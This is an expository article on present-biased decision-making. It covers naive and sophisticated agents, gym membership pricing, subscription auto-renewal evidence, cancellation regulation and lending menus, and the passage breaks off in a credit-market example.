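# Contracts for Present-Biased Agents: Naive and Sophisticated

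## Present bias, and the difference between naive and sophisticated agents

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, beyond the ordinary impatience that makes people want good things sooner. An agent with this bias (a person or anything else that makes choices) makes plans and then departs from them, even when it has learned nothing new. Economists call the agent naive if it fails to foresee this, and sophisticated if it foresees it and plans accordingly. The difference matters for contracts because people sign up for a gym, a loan or a job on one day and have to exercise, repay or work on other days, when their priorities will have shifted. The company offering the contract may know more about that shift than they do.

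### Why an exponential discounter keeps its plans

Economic models of choice over time give each period a utility, a number for how good or bad it is for the agent. An agent deciding today adds up the utilities of this period and all later ones, with smaller weights on those further off. In exponential discounting, the standard scheme, the weight on utility t periods ahead is δ to the power t, where the discount factor δ is at most 1. With δ = 0.9, a utility of 10 counts as 9 one period ahead and as 8.1 two periods ahead.

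Such an agent may be very impatient, but it never reverses a plan without new information. Suppose it chooses between something in period 5 and something in period 6. The weights on the two periods are δ⁵ and δ⁶ from period 0, δ and δ² from period 4, and 1 and δ from period 5. The later period always counts δ times as much as the earlier one, so an agent that preferred the period-6 option at the start still prefers it in period 5. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, also proved the converse, that if the weights depend on how far off a date is, an agent that keeps reconsidering its plan will keep confirming it only if it discounts at a constant rate. Agents with any other pattern are time-inconsistent, meaning that they rank the same future options differently as time passes.

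### The β-δ formula

The usual model of present bias adds one parameter to exponential discounting. At date t the agent maximises

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …), with β below 1.

The parameter β is an extra discount on all future periods. The agent discounts by βδ between this period and the next, and by δ alone between any two neighbouring periods after that. Setting β to 1 gives exponential discounting. In a lecture on the model, Laibson (2018) uses β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so today has weight 1 and every later period has weight 1/2. When the next period arrives, its weight rises from 1/2 to 1, while every period after it still has weight 1/2. The conflict between today's preferences and tomorrow's comes entirely from that increase.

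*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example of a plan reversing. On February 1, people choose between seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 and eight hours of it on April 15. O'Donoghue and Rabin suppose that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that most people would put the job off when April 1 arrived. Let each hour cost one unit of utility, and keep β = 1/2 and δ = 1. In February both dates are in the future, so the agent compares a cost of 3.5 with a cost of 4 and picks April 1. On April 1 the seven hours count in full, so the agent compares 7 with 4 and puts the job off.

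Phelps and Pollak used the formula in 1968 to describe how much a generation cares about its descendants relative to itself. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson applied it instead to a single person's choices over time. He called it quasi-hyperbolic because it approximates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later of humans. Those curves fall steeply over short delays and flatten out over long ones.

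Lowering δ instead of adding β would imply implausible long-run impatience, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show in *Present Bias*. Someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow, and discounts exponentially, has a yearly discount factor of 0.99 to the power 365, or 0.026, and so cares about forty times more about now than about a year from now, which nobody does. Even a gap of 0.1 percent a day compounds to a yearly factor of 0.69, which may seem plausible for the coming year but not between year seven and year eight, where the same factor must apply. With β in the model, short-run impatience can be noticeable while δ stays close to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that little evidence directly compares the β-δ form with a true hyperbola, but they point to experiments that pushed all payoffs some way into the future and found little departure from exponential discounting,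 as one would expect if the bias attaches only to now.

### What the agent expects of itself

Because a time-inconsistent agent may later want to abandon its earlier plans, theorists model it as a series of selves, one per period, each controlling only its own period's action. Today's self cares about the whole future but can't choose later actions, so its best action depends on what it thinks later selves will do.

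The model represents that forecast with one more number, β-hat, the value of β that the agent expects its future selves to have. In *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014), a fully sophisticated agent has β-hat equal to β and predicts its own behavior correctly. A fully naive agent has β-hat equal to 1 and expects to have no bias from the next period on. A partially naive agent has β-hat between β and 1, so it knows it will be tempted but underestimates how strongly. All three types choose the action that is best by today's weights, given their forecast. A naive and a sophisticated agent with the same β therefore have identical preferences in every period and differ only in their beliefs.

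Strotz had described most of this in other words. People who do not recognise the conflict keep repudiating their plans, and he called them spendthrifts. People who do recognise it may try to bind themselves in advance, which is the purpose of what economists now call commitment devices. Or they may give up on the ideal plan and look for the best one among those that they will actually carry out. He named this last strategy consistent planning, and it is what a sophisticated agent does when it has no way to bind itself. (A resolute agent, which carries out its original plan whatever it later prefers, belongs to neither type.)

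Real people seem to be a mixture of naive and sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin read Christmas clubs and alcohol clinics as a sign of sophistication, since someone who expected to behave well tomorrow would see no reason to pay for restraint. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will manage it tomorrow. β-hat has proved hard to estimate, and in a 2015 retrospective O'Donoghue and Rabin found that most data showed only that people have at least some sophistication, or at least some naivety.

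### A chore and a treat over four periods

Two examples in the 1999 paper show the effect of the forecast. A worker must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film at the local cinema. The films get better every week, so her loss from missing one is 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the week. Her reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday she picks, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Again β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

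A time-consistent worker writes the report on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3.

The naive worker compares a cost of 3 now with a cost of 5 next week, which at half weight is 2.5. She goes to the cinema, sure that she will write the report next Saturday. The next Saturday she compares 5 with half of 8, or 4, and goes to the cinema again. On the third Saturday she compares 8 with half of 13, or 6.5, and does the same. She has to write the report on the fourth Saturday, at a cost of 13, and misses the best film of the month.

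The sophisticated worker reasons backwards from the deadline. She foresees that on the third Saturday she would prefer to wait, because working would cost 8 and waiting has a discounted cost of 6.5. On the second Saturday, her choice is therefore between working at a cost of 5 and waiting until the fourth at a discounted cost of 6.5, so she will work. Knowing this, she takes the first Saturday off and procrastinates for one week, because the discounted cost of working on the second Saturday is 2.5, which is less than the cost of 3 for working immediately.

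Now suppose the same numbers are rewards. She has a coupon for one film in the next four weeks, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. The time-consistent agent waits for the last one. The naive agent also plans to wait for it, and she passes up the first two films because 3 and 5 are both less than 6.5, which is half of 13. In week three she takes the film, because 8 is more than 6.5. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would take the 8 in week three. In week two, waiting is therefore worth half of 8, so she would take the 5. In week one, waiting is worth half of 5, so she takes the 3.

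| Agent | Chore costing 3, 5, 8, 13 | Treat worth 3, 5, 8, 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Period 1, cost 3 | Period 4, reward 13 |
| Sophisticated | Period 2, cost 5 | Period 1, reward 3 |
| Naive | Period 4, cost 13 | Period 3, reward 8 |

In both cases the sophisticated agent acts before the naive one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that with a single task it never acts later. It is more pessimistic about its later selves, so waiting looks worse to it. This pessimism helps with a chore by discouraging delay, but with a treat it removes the reason to hold out, because the agent expects a later self to give in anyway.

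A small bias can cause large losses. Suppose β = 0.9, and a chore costs 1 in the first period and 10 percent more in each period after that, with a deadline in period 31. To a naive agent, doing the chore next period always seems to cost 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much as doing it now, so it waits thirty times and incurs a cost of about 17. A sophisticated agent delays by one period at most, because a delay of two would cost 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09 times as much as doing it now. If the chore is replaced by a reward that grows at the same rate, the sophisticated agent does worse. The naive agent waits until period 30 and gets almost 16, when it could have had 17 in period 31. The sophisticated agent works backward from the deadline, sees that it would take the reward in any later period it reached, and so takes 1 in the first period. In general, if no cost or reward can exceed X, the worst possible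 loss is 2X for naive agents with chores and for sophisticated agents with rewards, however close β is to 1. For the other two combinations, the worst loss is X(1 − β)/β, which approaches 0 as β approaches 1.

O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking these limits too literally. A little uncertainty about one's future selves might stop the unravelling. A naive agent might also eventually learn that it procrastinates, although they doubt that people reliably apply such lessons to their current project.

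Partial naivety can be as bad as full naivety. In the four-Saturday chore, a worker with β = 1/2 and β-hat = 0.7 expects her third-Saturday self to work, since 8 is less than 0.7 × 13 = 9.1. So she goes to the film on the second Saturday and ends up with the cost of 13, just as the fully naive worker does. With β-hat = 0.6, she predicts the third Saturday correctly and behaves like the sophisticated worker. The outcome jumps somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. Kőszegi shows that when a seller has designed the terms around the mistake, any β-hat above β can be enough to do the full damage.

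The rule that foresight helps with chores and hurts with treats holds only for a task done once. If the agent has to do something twice, waiting today can limit what tomorrow's self can do, and a sophisticated agent may then wait longer for a treat than a naive one. Foresight can also make an agent act too early. In one example from the 1999 paper, a student can write an essay on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The essay would be worth 12, 18 or 18 respectively, and she would miss sport worth 3, 8 or 13. Saturday is best on balance. But with β = 1/2 she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes a worse essay on Friday, earlier than someone with no self-control problem would.

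An observer who sees only one deadline may have trouble telling the types apart. If the chore can be done only on the first two Saturdays, both kinds of worker wait until the second. If a third Saturday is added at a cost of 8, the naive worker waits until the third, while the sophisticated one works on the first because she foresees that she would otherwise wait until the third too. Freeman, an economist at Simon Fraser University, has turned this contrast into a test. Of the two types, only a naive person can finish later because of an extra opportunity, and only a sophisticated person can finish earlier.

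### Whose preferences count

We need a standard to say that the naive worker loses by incurring a cost of 13, because the agent's preferences change from week to week. The usual standard is the agent's long-run preferences, with β set to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin motivate this choice with an imaginary period 0, in which the person has nothing to decide yet and weighs all later periods equally.

The main alternative is a Pareto criterion, which ranks one outcome above another only if no self would object. By this criterion, the naive worker's result is worse than writing the report on the first Saturday, which all her selves would have preferred. But the criterion cannot rank the first Saturday against the second, because the first week's self prefers the second (2.5 against 3) and the second week's self prefers the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin find the criterion too strict because one self's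 objection can block a ranking on which all the others agree. They also note that the two criteria often lead to the same conclusion.

Strotz doubted that the question has an answer, because he saw a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and choosing among their preferences raises the same difficulties as weighing one person's welfare against another's. He was less sceptical in practice. He would trust people to allocate their own resources among future dates as long as none of the dates was near, which is close to setting β to 1.

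### Utility, money and contracts

Discounting depends on when the agent enjoys or suffers something, which may not be when money is paid. A person with savings or access to credit can spend money before or after it arrives, so when choosing between two dated sums they should take the one with the higher present value, however biased they are. For the same reason, O'Donoghue and Rabin think the price of a purchase is usually best modelled as consumption forgone in the future, even if the buyer pays today. They also think experiments that only offer a choice between sooner and later money provide little evidence about present bias. One experiment they cite compared money with real, unpleasant effort and found the bias only for effort.

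In contract theory, a principal makes an offer that an agent accepts or declines, and the offer must satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint requires that the agent expect to do at least as well by accepting as by taking its best alternative. The incentive constraint requires that the agent prefer, when the time comes, to do what the principal wants. For a time-consistent agent, the same preferences determine whether both constraints hold. A present-biased agent decides whether to sign by forecasting its later behavior using β-hat, but its actual β determines what it then does.

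Suppose that a task takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings a reward worth 10 units in the next period. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, an agent signing up in advance values the deal at half of 10 − 6, or 2, so a naive agent signs, expecting to do the work. On the day, it weighs 6 units of effort against a reward discounted to 5 and does not do the work. The reward would have to be worth at least 12 to change that. A sophisticated agent foresees this and declines if signing costs anything. A principal who wants the work done has to raise the reward, but one who earns more when the agent fails to follow through has a reason not to. Kőszegi calls contracts built mainly to profit from such mistakes exploitative.

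## The gym membership: how sellers price for people who misjudge their self-control

Exercise takes effort on the day and improves health later, so a present-biased person who joins a gym will go less often than they planned. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier worked out how a profit-maximising gym would price for such a person in *Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004). In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), they studied what members of three health clubs paid and how often those members went. In the 2004 model, naive and sophisticated members both get cheap visits, and their contracts differ mostly in the fee and in the terms for renewing and cancelling.

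### Planned, predicted and actual visits

A customer signs a contract today and has one chance to visit the gym in the next period. She pays a fee L whether or not she goes, and a price p if she does. The visit takes effort c, which varies from day to day, so she learns it only on the day. It gives her a health benefit b one period later and costs the gym an amount a in staff time, towels and wear. The gym knows the customer's β and β-hat and how c varies, but it can't observe c on the day.

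Three rules describe her visits:

- When she signs, she wants to go whenever c is at most δb − p.
- She expects that she will go whenever c is at most β-hat × δb − p.
- On the day, she goes only if c is at most βδb − p.

The sophisticated customer correctly predicts the rule she will use to decide whether to go to the gym, so she also predicts her number of visits correctly, though she wishes she would go more often. The fully naive customer expects to follow the rule she wants to follow, and so to carry out her plan.

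### The price of a visit

At signing, the visit, its price and its benefit all lie in the future. Present bias shrinks them by the same factor, so it drops out of the decision to join. The customer joins if the visits she expects to make are worth at least L to her, beyond whatever her best alternative would give. The gym can therefore set L equal to the average of δb − p − c over the visits she expects, counting the days when she expects to stay away as zero, and then subtract the value of the alternative. Writing F(x) for the probability that c is at most x, the gym's profit is

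L + (p − a) × F(βδb − p),

less any cost of setting up the membership. The fee depends on the visits she expects to make and the second term on the visits she does make.

Now suppose the gym cuts p by a small amount. It can raise L, because she expects to save money on her visits and, if she has some sophistication, because she welcomes the extra push to go. Against this, the gym collects less on each actual visit, and it attracts some extra visits on which it may lose money. At the best price the gains and losses balance, which gives

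(a − p) × f(βδb − p) = [F(β-hat × δb − p) − F(βδb − p)] + (1 − β-hat) × δb × f(β-hat × δb − p),

where f is the density of c, or how common each level of effort is.

The term in square brackets is the share of visits that the customer expects to make but won't. The gym promises her a discount on those visits, charges her for it through L, and never has to give it. The last term measures how much she will pay to be pushed into going. Both terms are positive or zero, so a present-biased customer of either type pays less per visit than the visit costs the gym.

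For a sophisticated customer the bracket is zero and the densities cancel, leaving p = a − (1 − β)δb. The discount equals the part of the health benefit that she ignores on the day. At this price, her actual rule is to go whenever c is at most δb − a, which is when the visit's full benefit covers her effort and the gym's cost. A time-consistent customer, with β = 1, pays p = a and follows the same rule. For a fully naive customer the last term vanishes and only the bracket is left, so the gym discounts her visits only because she overestimates how many she will make.

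### A worked example

Suppose a visit has a health benefit of 20 and costs the gym 4, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Effort is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 40, setting up a membership costs nothing, and the customer's alternative is worth 0.

The sophisticated customer's price is 4 − 10 = −6, so the gym pays her 6 per visit. On the day, she compares her effort with the discounted benefit of 10 plus the payment of 6, so she goes when effort is at most 16, which happens 40 percent of the time. Her effort averages 8 on those visits, so each is worth 20 + 6 − 8 = 18 to her by her long-run preferences, and the gym can charge L = 0.4 × 18 = 7.2.

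The naive customer also gets a price of −6 and goes 40 percent of the time. But she expects to go whenever effort is at most 26, or 65 percent of the time. She therefore values membership at 0.65 × 13 = 8.45, and the gym charges her that amount. Membership is actually worth 7.2 to her, so she loses 1.25.

| Customer | Price per visit | Visits expected | Visits made | Fee L | Customer's gain | Gym's profit |
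|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 4 | 40% | 40% | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Sophisticated | −6 | 40% | 40% | 7.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Fully naive | −6 | 65% | 40% | 8.45 | −1.25 | 4.45 |

The naive customer loses money because, on 25 percent of occasions, she expects to go but stays at home. She thought those visits would be worth 5 each on average, so she loses 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. A partially naive customer loses less in this example. With β-hat = 0.75, she expects to go 52.5 percent of the time and overpays by about 0.94.

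The result also depends on the gym having no rival. If competing gyms drove profits down to zero, they would all charge both naive and sophisticated customers a fee of 4 for the same contract, and the naive customer would keep the 1.25.

### What depends on the uniform distribution

The two types face the same price in this example only because every level of effort is equally common. A small price cut is worth 0.65 per unit of the reduction to the sophisticated customer, who will save money on the 40 percent of occasions when she goes and will also benefit from being pushed into going slightly more often. The naive customer values the cut equally because she expects to go on 65 percent of occasions.

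Suppose instead that effort falls between 0 and 20 on 80 percent of days and between 20 and 40 on the rest, evenly within each range. The sophisticated customer still faces a price of −6 and goes when effort is at most 16, which is now 64 percent of the time. Some of the visits the naive customer wrongly expects to make fall on days when effort exceeds 20, which are rarer, so the gym gains less by promising discounts on those visits. Her price rises to about −3.4 and she goes only 54 percent of the time, less often than her long-run preferences favor. If high-effort days were more common than low-effort ones, the gym would give her a larger discount than the sophisticated customer, and she would go too often. In general, naivety can cause inefficient use as well as an excessive fee, while the sophisticated customer uses the gym efficiently whatever the distribution.

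The formula also assumes that the customer feels the price on the day of her visit, although paying usually means giving up consumption later. If she discounts the price along with the benefit, the gym has to pay her more to come, so the price per visit for the sophisticated customer above is −12 instead of −6. The price of a visit is below cost in either case.

Real gyms don't pay people to turn up, perhaps because people could collect the money without exercising. The nearest practical contract is a flat fee with free visits, which most clubs sell. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 health clubs around Boston and found that 87 offered a monthly contract and 90 an annual one, neither with a charge per visit.

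### When the pleasure comes first

The results reverse for goods that are enjoyable now but have downsides later. The same formula applies with a negative b, so the seller charges more for each use than it costs to provide.

Suppose a treat gives immediate pleasure equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 and does 20 worth of harm later. It costs the seller 4, and again β = 1/2. The seller charges 14 per use, and the customer uses it when the pleasure is at least 24, which is 40 percent of the time. A sophisticated customer welcomes the high price as a restraint, but she would still lose 0.8 on average from having access, so the seller has to pay her that much to sign. A naive customer expects to use it only 15 percent of the time. She pays 0.45 to sign and ends up 1.25 worse off than if she had declined. Credit cards with low introductory rates fit this pattern, since people who plan to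 borrow little are not put off by what borrowing will cost later.

### Renewal, cancellation and back-loaded fees

So far the contract covers a single visit. The 2004 paper adds another period, in which the customer may stay or leave, and naivety affects the contract most here.

Suppose a membership renews for a second term unless the customer cancels, and cancelling takes 3 units of effort on the day. The second term's fee exceeds its value to her by 5.9. Again β = 1/2 and δ = 1. On the day, she compares 3 now with half of 5.9, or 2.95, and doesn't cancel. If she is fully naive, she signs up expecting to compare 3 with the full 5.9 and cancel. Anyone with a β-hat above about 0.51 also expects to cancel.

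The sophisticated customer knows that she will stay and overpay by 5.9, so she signs only if the first term is discounted by that much, and the seller gains nothing. The naive customer expects to cancel, so she asks for a discount of only 3 to cover the effort of cancelling, and the seller gains the other 2.9. If the seller raises the effort of cancelling to 6, it can raise the overcharge to 11.8 and its gain to 5.8.

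When a customer overestimates her future self-control, the seller has reason to renew her contract automatically, so that she must act to leave, and to make cancelling inconvenient. The seller also has reason to set low fees at first and high fees later, because the customer expects to leave before the high fees begin. DellaVigna and Malmendier find that these features appear whenever β-hat exceeds β, even slightly, whether the good's benefits are delayed or immediate. By contrast, a slightly naive customer loses only a little from how visits are priced.

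### What members of three clubs did

The 2006 study covers 7,752 people who joined one of three clubs in New England from April 1997 onwards. The records include the contracts members chose and, because staff swiped their cards at every visit, the days they came.

At the two larger clubs, a monthly contract cost between $70 and $85 at full price and renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or by written note. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after twelve months unless the member signed up again. People could also pay $12 for a single visit or $100 for a ten-visit pass. Of the 7,752 members, 89 percent began with the monthly contract. Employers paid part of many members' fees, so the main comparisons use the 866 monthly members who paid at least $70 themselves.

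In their first six months, members on monthly contracts paid an average of $75.26 a month and came 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. They could have paid $10 a visit with ten-visit passes, and only 20 percent of them paid less than $10. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member spent $1,423, and would have spent $614 less by buying passes for the same number of visits. Members on annual contracts paid $15.22 a visit in their first year, but over the whole membership they lost almost nothing compared with buying passes, because their contracts ended by default.

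Paying a high price per visit is not by itself evidence of naivety. In the worked example, suppose that members visit free and non-members pay 10 a time. On the day, a sophisticated customer never pays 10 for a benefit of 20 that she values at half, so the single-visit option is worth nothing to her. With free visits she would go a quarter of the time, and she would pay up to 3.75 for membership, or 15 per visit. The fully naive customer would also pay up to 3.75. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that a flat fee may serve as a commitment device. The $614 overstates the harm to members who use it that way, since they would have exercised less if they had paid per visit with a pass.

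Two other findings are harder to reconcile with sophistication, and one concerns forecasts. Interviewers in a California shopping mall asked 48 randomly chosen health club users how often they expected to go in the following month. They expected 9.5 visits on average, while members of the three clubs averaged 4.17. The gap is only suggestive, because the people in the mall were not members of those clubs and nobody recorded how often they then went. But average attendance in the club data stayed under 4.75 visits a month in 23 of 24 groups by age, sex and club, and it would be odd if the people in the mall happened to go twice as often. When asked to suppose that they would go five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass.

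Members were also slow to cancel. Among unsubsidised members who paid no joining fee, an average of 2.31 full months passed between the last visit and the end of a monthly contract, at a cost of $187. One in five waited at least four months. Someone who has stopped going wastes $2.33 a day on a $70 monthly membership, and cancelling takes a letter or a trip to the club. Assuming that on at least one day in five the effort of cancelling is equivalent to losing no more than $10, DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a time-consistent member would wait at most 4.3 days on average. A sophisticated member with β = 0.8 would wait at most 5.3 days, because she foresees that she would keep putting it off. Even with β = 0.5, a sophisticated member who still goes occasionally and would save only $1 a day by cancelling waits less than 15 days.

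A naive member can wait much longer. If cancelling takes effort worth about $15 to her and saves $1 a day, then with β = 0.7 the choice is roughly between $15 now and 0.7 × $16, or $11.20, tomorrow. Like the naive worker with her report, she keeps putting it off, and she cancels only on an unusually easy day. The calibration produces an average delay of over 60 days and a one-in-five chance of waiting more than 120, both matching the records. The fit depends on the effort of cancelling being much the same from day to day. If it varies a lot, easy days come sooner and the predicted delay is too short.

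Comparing the two memberships gives a further test, because only the monthly one renews by default. Monthly members were 17 percent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled in the fifteenth month, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences, even though annual members had come about 10 percent more often in their second to fourth months. Monthly members had also been paying extra each month for the right to leave. By the twenty-seventh month the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

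The same effect appears in attendance. Annual members who stayed into a second year came 5.98 times a month, compared with 4.36 for all annual members in the first year, because those who rarely came had left when their contracts expired. Only 35 people were in the second-year group. Among monthly members, attendance fell from 4.36 visits a month in the first six months to 3.63 in the next six, because people who rarely came were still enrolled.

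### Rival explanations

The 2006 paper considers nine possible explanations, several of which fail to fit at least one finding. Risk aversion can't explain much when the sums are this small. For the trouble of buying passes to be the reason, avoiding a few minutes of filling in a form would have to be worth over $70. People might join when they are most enthusiastic and take time to notice that their enthusiasm has faded. That would explain late cancellation, but not why they overpay from the start or why the annual contract works out so differently.

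Forgetting is a stronger explanation. A member who never thinks about the gym won't cancel a monthly contract, which renews automatically, whereas an annual contract expires on its own. But people who knew they were forgetful would be wary of automatic renewal, and about nine in ten members chose the monthly contract. Forgetting to cancel also can't explain why members paid $17 a visit in the first months. Forgetting fits the evidence only if members overestimated their attendance as well as their memory.

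Sales pressure could account for many of the choices, since the club earns more from memberships than from passes. A health insurer had told 1,566 of the members in writing that they could either take a discount on membership or pay $6 a visit. Those who took monthly memberships still paid an average of $10.31 a visit in their first six months. They knew about the cheaper option, although staff may have talked them out of it.

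That leaves two kinds of overconfidence. A partially naive member overestimates her future self-control, so she expects to exercise and to cancel. Another member might have no self-control problem but overestimate how efficiently she will get things done. Both kinds predict the same behaviour in these data, and DellaVigna and Malmendier do not claim to separate them. They find that members who paid more per visit also waited longer to cancel. The correlation is modest, about 0.19, but it is what one would expect if a single trait, stronger in some people than in others, caused both the higher cost and the delay.

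The records show much more about what members did than about what they had expected to do. They also cover only people who joined, so they leave out anyone who foresaw the trouble of canceling and decided not to sign up.

### Subscriptions in general

Since then, many more businesses have adopted contracts like the monthly membership, and economists have measured what automatic renewal is worth to them. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large American payment card network to study ten popular services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security. When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new details to keep the service, so for a month or so doing nothing leads to cancellation instead of renewal.

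On average, services lost 8 percent of their original subscribers per month around a card replacement, compared with 2 percent per month at other times. A new card would make little difference if everyone who was paying wanted the service. The larger loss appeared at all ten services, whether the card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. Spending on groceries and petrol returned to its old level on the new card, so cardholders had not generally switched to another card and taken their subscriptions with them.

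Einav and colleagues fitted two models to these patterns. In the first, subscribers are attentive only in some months, and cancel then if the service is no longer worth its price. The estimated chance of being attentive in an ordinary month averages 18 percent and varies from 4 to 50 percent across services. In the second, subscribers are always attentive, but cancelling has a cost. Inertia raises sellers' revenue by an average of 87 percent in the first model and 120 percent in the second. In the first model, the gain is 14 percent for one service and 230 percent for another, whose typical subscriber stays 14.2 months but would have left after 3.9 without inertia.

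The card data can't show which of the two models is right, though Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more. Neither model includes present bias, and procrastination could produce much the same pattern as either. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) puts even more weight on inattention, with a theory in which a firm chooses the length of a free trial mainly for its effect on customers' attention. Firms would still have reason to back-load fees under inattention, because they can profit from customers who forget to cancel as well as from those who keep putting it off.

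The revenue estimates also take the set of subscribers as given and assume that people sign up without thinking about their later inertia. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) tested this assumption in an experiment. A large European newspaper made trial offers with randomly varied terms to 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. Some trials turned into full-price subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials also lasted either two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99.

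During the promotion, 35 percent fewer readers took out any subscription when the offer renewed automatically than when it did not. The two offers would have been equally popular if readers had ignored their future inertia or felt sure of cancelling in time. Those who accepted automatic renewal often stayed too long. Just after the trial, the automatic-renewal group had between 20 and 38 percent more subscription days than the other group, and its extra subscribers hardly read the newspaper. The difference shrank as they cancelled, and after a year the other group had more subscription days. Readers who had seen the automatic-renewal offer were 23 percent less likely to become paying subscribers at any point in the 20 months.

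Miller and colleagues estimate from a simple choice model that 35 to 55 percent of readers had no inertia. The rest had an 81 to 85 percent chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they wanted to end. Of these inert readers, 83 to 92 percent were sophisticated, meaning they knew how inert they would be. By these figures, about 4 to 11 percent of everyone who saw an offer was fully naive.

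This seems to contradict the gym study, but the two samples differ. Naive readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as in the population, because most sophisticated readers had stayed away. A researcher who looked only at people who took the trial and then paid for at least a month would have found conversion 1,200 percent higher with automatic renewal, and would have concluded that it was excellent business. Health club records also leave out the people who stayed away, so the 2006 findings may be fairly accurate about people who sign monthly contracts and still exaggerate how naive people are in general.

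The newspaper result has limits too. The model assumes that readers foresee their inertia either fully or not at all, because the data could not identify partial naivety, but in the theory even a small misjudgement is enough to make back-loaded fees profitable. The model also counts readers as sophisticated if they foresee inertia from any cause, including forgetfulness, so the estimates don't measure how many people know their own β. Some readers may have stayed away because the terms annoyed them, and the model includes a separate penalty for this. The result comes from one newspaper and may not carry over to gyms, because a reader at a paywall can easily find free news elsewhere, whereas someone in a gym lobby has already made the trip.

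Automatic renewal earns the seller more from each person who signs up but deters some people from signing up. At the newspaper, the loss from deterred customers outweighed the extra revenue within a year. Whether the same would be true for the services in the card data depends on how many potential customers turned them down, which can't be learned from card records.

### Rules on cancelling

Regulators have mostly tried to make leaving easier. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission announced a "click to cancel" rule in October 2024 that would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. A 2010 statute on online sales still requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, and some states have stricter laws. In the European Union, a directive that took effect in June 2026 requires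 online sellers to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract. The button covers only the legal withdrawal period, normally 14 days, so it does little for someone who loses interest months later. The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further, requiring reminders before renewal, new cooling-off periods and an easy way to cancel, but the government has since delayed these subscription rules until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

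In the model, making cancellation easier directly limits how much a seller can overcharge a naive customer. It does less for people who have forgotten that they are paying. Reminders reach them, but the subscription still continues if they do nothing. Einav and colleagues simulated a stronger rule, under which a subscription would end every six months unless the customer chose to keep it. The rule removed 45 percent of the extra revenue from inertia in the inattention model and 48 percent in the other model, assuming no change in prices or in who signs up.

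## The loan with an easy way to postpone repayment

A lender can put a menu in the contract, such as a choice between repaying quickly on good terms and repaying later on bad ones. The borrower chooses between them when the first payment is due. A borrower who overestimates her self-control signs because of the option she expects to choose, which economists call the baseline option. When the time comes, she picks the other one, called the alternative option, and the lender profits from that choice. The baseline can be very generous, because the lender doesn't expect her to take it.

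### A menu as a bet about future tastes

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, analysed such menus as bets between a seller and a customer. In their example, a casino visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay at most $6 for it, but after one game he would pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino lets him choose between paying $6 per game and getting the first game free, with the option to buy ten more for $49.99. A visitor who is sure that his tastes won't change takes the free game, planning to stop there, but ends up paying $49.99 for ten more. A visitor who foresees the change pays $6 for one game, because he won't want a second at that price.

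Eliaz and Spiegler call the single free game the imaginary action and the eleven games the real action. Each side thinks it is getting the better of the other, since the visitor expects a free game and the casino expects $49.99. If they could contract directly on the visitor's future tastes, they would want to bet without limit. But nobody else can observe his tastes, so the payment has to depend on what he does, and the casino can't take more than the extra games will seem worth to him at the time.

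In the general model, customers differ in the probability they assign to their tastes staying the same, which is 0 for a fully sophisticated customer and 1 for a fully naive one. The seller knows that their tastes will change but can't tell the customers apart, so it offers several contracts and lets each customer choose one. The relatively sophisticated customers all choose a contract that commits them to what they want now. The more naive customers choose exploitative contracts, and the seller's profit rises with the customer's naivety.

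### Cheap if repaid on time

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) use the same idea to explain some features of consumer credit in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*. In their model, a borrower receives c in period 0 and repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Repaying x lowers her utility by k(x), which rises more than in proportion to x. At signing, her utility is c − k(q) − k(r). She doesn't discount the repayments relative to c, because people often borrow for things they will enjoy later, such as a house. In period 1, however, she minimises k(q) + βk(r), so she is tempted to leave too much for period 2. At signing, she expects to use β-hat instead of β. Lenders compete until they break even, and for simplicity they face an interest rate of zero.

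Suppose that β = 1/2 and that repaying x hundred dollars is as bad for her as losing x²/2 hundred dollars of consumption. Repaying $100 is then as bad as losing $50 of consumption, and repaying $200 is as bad as losing $200.

A sophisticated borrower borrows $200 under a contract with only one repayment schedule, $100 in each period. Her gain is 200 − 50 − 50 = $100, the most she can get.

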